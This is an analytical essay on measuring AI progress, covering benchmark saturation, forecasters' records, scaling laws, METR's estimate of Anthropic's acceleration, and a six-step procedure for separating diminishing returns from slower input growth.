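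Estimates of the gap between tests and real work vary greatly. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. In November, Naam calculated that the horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. The estimates differ partly because Naam compared a forecast with internal results and required an 80% success rate. But even on Greenblatt's smaller estimate, anyone who plans around benchmark horizons will expect too much of models at work.

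### How the choice of tests distorts the picture

Researchers tend to retire tests once models saturate them and to build new ones from tasks that models fail. For example, if 1,000 tasks represent everything people might ask of a model, and this year's best model can do 700 of them while next year's can do those and 150 more, the real gain is 15 percentage points. An old test drawn from the first 700 tasks will show 100% in both years, so someone who follows only that test will see a plateau. A new test made up of the 300 failures will go from 0% to 50%, which will lead someone who follows only that test to greatly overestimate the gain.

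Part of the rise in scores on a new test can also be luck. If a model succeeds at certain tasks half the time, and researchers keep only the tasks it failed on the first try, its recorded score will be 0%. On the next try it will score about 50% without having improved.

Retiring tests makes it harder to compare models over several years. When Lovely looked for GPT-4's scores on the eight main benchmarks in a recent composite, he found only one, and it was for a later version of the model.

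Replacing a test with a harder one under the same name can also hide progress. At the end of 2025, the best score was 72.6% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. In September 2026, OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, where the model worked for about 40 minutes on each task. A chart of both results would show no improvement in nine months. OSWorld's developers had also changed most of the original test's tasks in July 2025.

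Benchmarks also distort forecasts because they favor tasks whose answers are easy to check. Wildeford points out that reinforcement learning helps most on these same tasks, so benchmarks over-represent the areas in which models improve fastest. This bias makes progress look broader than it is, while saturated benchmarks make it look slower, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

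### Forecasters' records

The AI Digest survey is a good test of whether forecasters can allow for these problems. Most of its 421 respondents worked on or had studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents could also give a range they believed had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Best result when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual result | Ranges that contained it |
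|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

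On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%, though Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result by about six points after publishing its review.

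The forecasters did worst on revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of this error, but Epoch AI estimates that they would still have forecast only about $19 billion with the correct one. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

Forecasters with good overall records also made clear mistakes on particular tests. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, came 10th out of 413 ranked participants. He did worst relative to other participants on SWE-bench Verified, where he predicted too much progress, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

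The group's own scenario erred in the same direction. When the group compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was an exception, reaching about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

Forecasts for 2026 have more often been too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey and now works at METR, reviewed her predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated 2025 progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. For the end of 2026, she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, up from less than five hours, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

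Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, said her forecasts "already feel much too conservative". Cotra didn't rely on the exact estimate, because the test was nearly saturated and the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence.

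In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The horizon reported in November is a working week, which is well above her January forecast and well below her March one. She was right that her January forecast was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected, unless METR's new tasks understate what models can do or the horizon jumps sharply in the last weeks of the year.

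Other forecasters have also changed direction quickly. Greenblatt more than reversed his August 2025 revision within eight months. The AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, had expected AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers to arrive in late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his estimate to mid-2028.

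By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They based this mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, not on a benchmark. Revisions that reverse within months suggest that forecasters give too much weight to the latest models.

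Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 are about specific tasks rather than percentage scores. In each of five areas, she named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of August 13, which she reached with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Verdict | Task with a 20% chance | Verdict |
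|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Organising events | Arrange a child's birthday party | Unclear | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not yet |
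| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and she left the last verdict open only because people doubted that a model could explain its results well enough to write the paper. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes also makes them easier for AI. She still expected poor reliability and judgement to hold models back on the wedding task, where a mistake with the venue or the caterers could be expensive.

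## How can diminishing returns be told from slow improvement?

To tell diminishing returns from slow improvement, we need to know how much computing power, money, research time or other input went into each gain. A chart of scores over time shows only how fast models improved. In late 2026 models were improving quickly, but there were signs that each gain took more research effort than the last. The best evidence comes from inside the AI companies, and most of it isn't public.

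### Pace and returns

If we count input in tenfold rises, which is convenient for AI, the formula for the pace of improvement is:

points per year = points per tenfold rise × tenfold rises per year

Suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) adds 10 points to a capability index. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the index rises by 10 points a year. If it grows only 3.2-fold a year, it takes about two years to grow tenfold, so the index rises by about 5 points a year, even though each tenfold rise still adds 10 points.

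| Situation | Yearly growth of effective compute | Points per tenfold rise | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10-fold | 10 | 10 |
| Slower input growth | 3.2-fold | 10 | 5 |
| Lower returns | 10-fold | 5 | 5 |
| Lower returns and faster input growth | 100-fold | 5 | 10 |

Slower input growth and lower returns both give 5 points a year, so a chart of the index over time would look the same in either case, but the remedies are very different. A developer whose input growth has slowed can get back to 10 points a year by returning to tenfold annual growth, while one whose returns have halved needs hundredfold annual growth. After three years, the second developer would be using a million times the original effective compute instead of a thousand times.

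The last row of the table shows that returns can fall while the pace of improvement stays steady. This could happen when companies have more and more money to spend. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If spending on computing power had grown at the same rates, the gain from each tenfold rise in spending could have fallen by about 44% between 2024 and 2026 without slowing the pace of improvement.

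Progress could also slow even if each tenfold rise in computing power helped as much as ever, because computing power itself might grow more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, along with computing power, and that nobody knows whether computing power can keep growing this fast until 2030. In their model, investment in computing power also leads to better algorithms, so less investment would slow both.

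Counting in tenfold rises hides how fast the amount of computation grows. Going from 1 unit of computation to 10 takes 9 extra units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90. If each step adds 10 points to a model's score, returns are constant per tenfold rise but fall by nine-tenths per extra unit. People sometimes disagree about diminishing returns in AI only because they measure computation in these different ways.

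### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors will shrink as developers use more computation or data. Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting new text, typically follows a power law:

loss = floor + a ÷ computation^b

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers estimate the other numbers in the formula from smaller training runs. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor starts at 1.00 and each tenfold rise in computation removes a fifth of what is left. It then falls to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. The improvements shrink (0.20, 0.16 and 0.13), while each takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Returns to raw computation therefore diminish even when a model performs as predicted, so it is more useful to ask whether the model does worse than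 the formula predicts. In this example, a model trained with 100 times the original computation should reach 0.64, and something has gone wrong if it reaches only 0.72.

In an exchange with a reader on Econlib in November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner said he expected severe diminishing returns to training data. He wrote that someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows a lot of economics, and that reading 100 more wouldn't even double that knowledge. He also cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's Orion model had fallen short of the company's hopes.

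The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that AI researchers had measured these diminishing returns long ago and used them to design their models: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." When researchers promised big gains from more data, they usually meant about ten times as much, not an extra 10% or 50%. The rumours about Orion mattered only if the model had done worse than the known curve, and Gwern listed several other things that might have happened:

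- The training run itself had failed.
- OpenAI had used less extra computation than people assumed. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times as much, so a tenfold increase would bring a much subtler gain.
- The model predicted text as well as expected but did no better on benchmarks.
- The model did better on benchmarks, but users didn't find it more useful.

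OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Later data rule out some of these explanations. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of these losses next to scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
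| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so the training run had not failed, and the improvement did carry over to benchmarks. But o1 and o3 gained more from reinforcement learning, with hardly any change in loss, so GPT-4.5 would have disappointed anyone who compared it with them, whether or not it was on the scaling curve. To tell whether it was, we would also need to know how much computation OpenAI used to train it.

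The same gap affects the most striking data of 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The title of Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is clearly right as a statement about pace. But the faster fall doesn't show that returns have improved. OpenAI may have found much better methods, or it may have spent far more on training, and either would make the loss fall faster.

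Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warns that pretraining loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

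Returns can diminish for one use of computation but not for another. The charts OpenAI published with o1 and o3 allow a rough comparison of two uses, reinforcement learning and thinking time (the computation a model uses to answer a question). The scores are from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Converting them to log-odds adjusts for the S-shaped curve.

| What OpenAI increased | Size of increase | Accuracy | Gain in log-odds per tenfold rise |
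|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time (o1) | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (o1 and o3) | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 0.8 |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped only about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time. But the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning was about the same over the longer range as over the shorter one, so it showed no sign of diminishing.

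Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings the same gain in log-odds but raises the total bill by a larger percentage. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and a company starts with 1 unit of reinforcement learning. Raising that to 10 units increases the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, to 200, and the one after that by 450%, to 1,100. The early gains added little to the total cost because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that this period was ending, since xAI was apparently using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

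This reasoning led some people to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. METR's November update still found growth of about tenfold a year, though the slowdown could still come in 2027. So far, either returns to reinforcement learning have held up better than expected or other improvements, with the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss an obvious candidate, have made up for weaker returns.

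Unlike training, thinking time costs a company money on every question. If a model needs 100 times as much computation to raise its score from 20% to 80%, an answer that cost one cent now costs a dollar. A mathematician will pay that for help with a proof, but few people would pay it for a recipe. Returns also depend on the task. For example, longer reasoning did not consistently improve predictions of economic effects.

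### How fast are algorithms improving?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $36 million to train this year could be matched next year for $6 million and the year after for $1 million.

Ho and colleagues got this figure by combining the trend in capability with estimates of the computation used to train frontier models. They then estimated statistically how much of the improvement came from extra computation and attributed the rest to better software. Other methods give very different results. An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023 found an improvement of about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models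 from 2023 to 2025, by tracking the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of computation to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The commenter expected that excluding these two models would give a figure close to earlier estimates.

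Any calculation of returns depends heavily on the choice of estimate. Suppose raw training computation grows fourfold a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, its rate since September 2024.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Index points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 13.0 |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 10.1 |
| 16-fold | 64-fold | 7.8 |
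| 60-fold | 240-fold | 5.9 |

For the same scores and the same computers, the estimated return varies by a factor of more than two depending on the method. An analyst who used the threefold estimate for older models and the 16-fold estimate for recent ones would find sharply diminishing returns only because the method had changed.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the computation behind its models. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, the true gain in efficiency is larger than their data show. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to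 test new algorithms.

A deeper problem with using effective compute to look for diminishing returns is that researchers can't observe the efficiency of algorithms directly, so they infer it from capability. Suppose capability rises only half as much next year as this year, although developers increase training computation at the usual rate. From the same data, one analyst could report that returns to effective compute had halved, and another that algorithms had improved more slowly.

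The clean way to separate the two is to train models with the old and new algorithms using equal amounts of computation. The comparison must be repeated with several amounts, because some improvements matter more in larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design called the LSTM grows with scale, so a comparison of small models would miss much of it. Outsiders can rarely run such experiments, so they are better off comparing progress with independently counted inputs, such as chips, money and researchers.

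### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed look at these inputs so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

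| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 probably reflects the uncertainty better than the 95% interval. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

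METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI systems' help with research accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considered this very uncertain. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

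If METR is right, the extra input was research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much of it Anthropic would have needed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computation and on algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they used to account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast, and if they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times.
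2. To find better algorithms, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. To cover a range of two to three times, that means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. After months of faster progress, the increase needed to keep it up is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

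Staff told METR in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to her figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can also feel much faster without speeding up the whole company. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is just part of the work and labour is just one of the inputs.

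Cotra estimates that it takes ten times as much research labour to double the pace of progress, which implies strongly diminishing returns. Yet progress at the company in the estimate was speeding up, because its research labour grew fast enough to more than make up for the shrinking return, as in the last row of the first table.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments too. He models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. To make software improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold on its own, but only threefold if Anthropic also doubled its research compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an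 increase in compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues instead that progress sped up because labour grew faster, even though computing power did not. He thinks this counts against economists who believe that a shortage of computing power would cancel out most of the benefit of extra labour. He also thinks that some of the speed-up came without extra effort because reinforcement learning had made improvements easier to find, which would be a case of rising returns.

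Figures on how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments would help settle this disagreement. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how companies allocate their computing power and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. But according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped, halfway through METR's assessment, a planned check of its split between capabilities and safety research.

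The larger obstacle is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson and Mowshowitz both take METR's judgement seriously, which seems reasonable given its access, but one evaluator's reading of private data is a weak basis for a firm conclusion.

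### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September, before METR's report. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but argues that progress gets harder as it goes on, so developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the pace. He calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

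A loop would sustain itself if a 10-point gain in capability sped up research enough to produce another 10 points. A loop only a fifth as strong would turn the first 10 points into 2 more, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. AI would speed up progress somewhat, but the effect would die out unless people kept adding money and computing power.

Naam and Cotra agree that ideas are getting harder to find, but disagree about whether AI's contribution can grow quickly enough to compensate. METR's finding is evidence against Naam's statement that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, although a company can double its pace once without starting a self-sustaining loop. Davidson considers such a loop only moderately more likely than before and thinks it "could go either way".

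None of this is evidence of a plateau. Naam expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress and that he could be doing the same.

### When extra capability is worth less

Returns can also diminish for the person using the model. A navigation app that locates a car to within 5 metres instead of 50 saves its driver many wrong turns. The driver won't notice another tenfold improvement, to half a metre. For a self-driving car, which has to stay in its lane, the second improvement is worth far more than the first. Tyler Cowen's claim that answers to ordinary questions can't get much better is mostly about usefulness to the user, and it could be true even if developers got more improvement from each dollar every year.

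A small technical gain can also be unusually valuable. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is only half as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning probably contributed too, but mathematicians got new proofs over a range of loss where an ordinary user might have seen little change.

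To measure usefulness, a tester has to find out how much users would pay for the better model, or how much time it saves them. The tester can't work out either from benchmark scores and training costs.

### A procedure in six steps

A tester who sees a flat score can narrow down the explanation in the following order, which starts with the cheapest checks.

1. Audit the answer key. Experts recheck the questions that the best models miss. If they side with the models, the score has reached its ceiling, and the task is finished or the test worn out. If the key is right, the models still have something to learn.
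2. Test harder versions of the same task, using new questions. If old and new models are all nearly perfect on these too, the task is probably finished. If the newer models do clearly better, the original test was worn out. If every model gets stuck well below the ceiling, progress on this kind of task may really have stopped.
3. Re-plot the scores on other scales, such as log-odds and error rates. If the gains shrink in percentage points but not in log-odds, the S-shaped curve may explain the slowdown. If they shrink on every sensible scale, improvement has probably slowed, for reasons still to be found.
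4. Hold cost fixed by giving every model the same budget per question. If the newer model's lead disappears, it came from more thinking time. If the newer model matches the old score for a tenth of the price, developers have been making models cheaper, and the flat score conceals real progress. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare AI agents whose performance changes with spending.
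5. Plot the gains against input as well as time. If each tenfold rise in input still brings the same gain but input is growing more slowly, the explanation is slow improvement. If each tenfold rise brings less than before, returns are diminishing. Where a scaling law exists, the tester should also check whether the results are worse than it predicts.
6. State predictions beforehand. Before the next model comes out, each explanation should yield a number. The one whose number turns out right gains support, and if none does, the tester has probably missed a cause.

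Several explanations can be true at once, so a clear result at one step is no reason to skip the rest.

### The procedure applied to a microeconomics test

STEER-ME, the benchmark of textbook microeconomics, suits this procedure because a program can generate new questions and calculate the answers. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 94%, 96% and 97% on its multiple-choice questions. These scores and the ones that follow are made up for illustration.

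The tester first checks the answer key for errors. STEER-ME found very few faulty question templates, so errors are unlikely to explain the 3% that the newest model missed. If a recheck of the missed questions confirms this, the model's score can still rise by up to three points, which is too little to show a large gain.

Next, the tester makes the questions harder by removing the answer options, because earlier models had often found the right answer by trying each one. On 2,000 new questions of this kind, the three models score 50%, 65% and 76%. The multiple-choice test had saturated while the models were still improving at economics. But the gain from one model to the next fell from 15 points to 11, so progress may have slowed.

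In log-odds, the gains are 0.62 and 0.53. The S-shaped curve therefore explains some of the shrinkage but not all of it.

The tester then finds that the newest model used five times as much computation per question as its predecessor. When limited to the same amount, it scores 72%. This reduces the second year's gain to 0.33 in log-odds, about half the first year's. The rest of the improvement came from longer thinking.

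The tester now needs to know what the developers spent on research and training. If spending grew tenfold in the first year and 3.2-fold in the second, the gain per tenfold rise in spending was 0.62 and then 0.64. Returns held steady, and progress slowed because spending grew more slowly. If spending grew tenfold in each year, the gain per tenfold rise fell from 0.62 to 0.33, which is a clear case of diminishing returns. The scores are identical in the two cases, so an outsider who guessed the spending wrong would reach the opposite conclusion.

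Suppose the spending grew 3.2-fold, and the developers plan to spend ten times as much on next year's model. If returns stay the same, the model should score about 83% on new questions with the same budget. If returns are about to halve, as a sceptic might expect, it should score about 78%. With 2,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score in this range by less than one point, so a result near either number would be strong evidence against the other prediction. A score of 80% or 81% would not settle which was right, and the question would stay open for another year.
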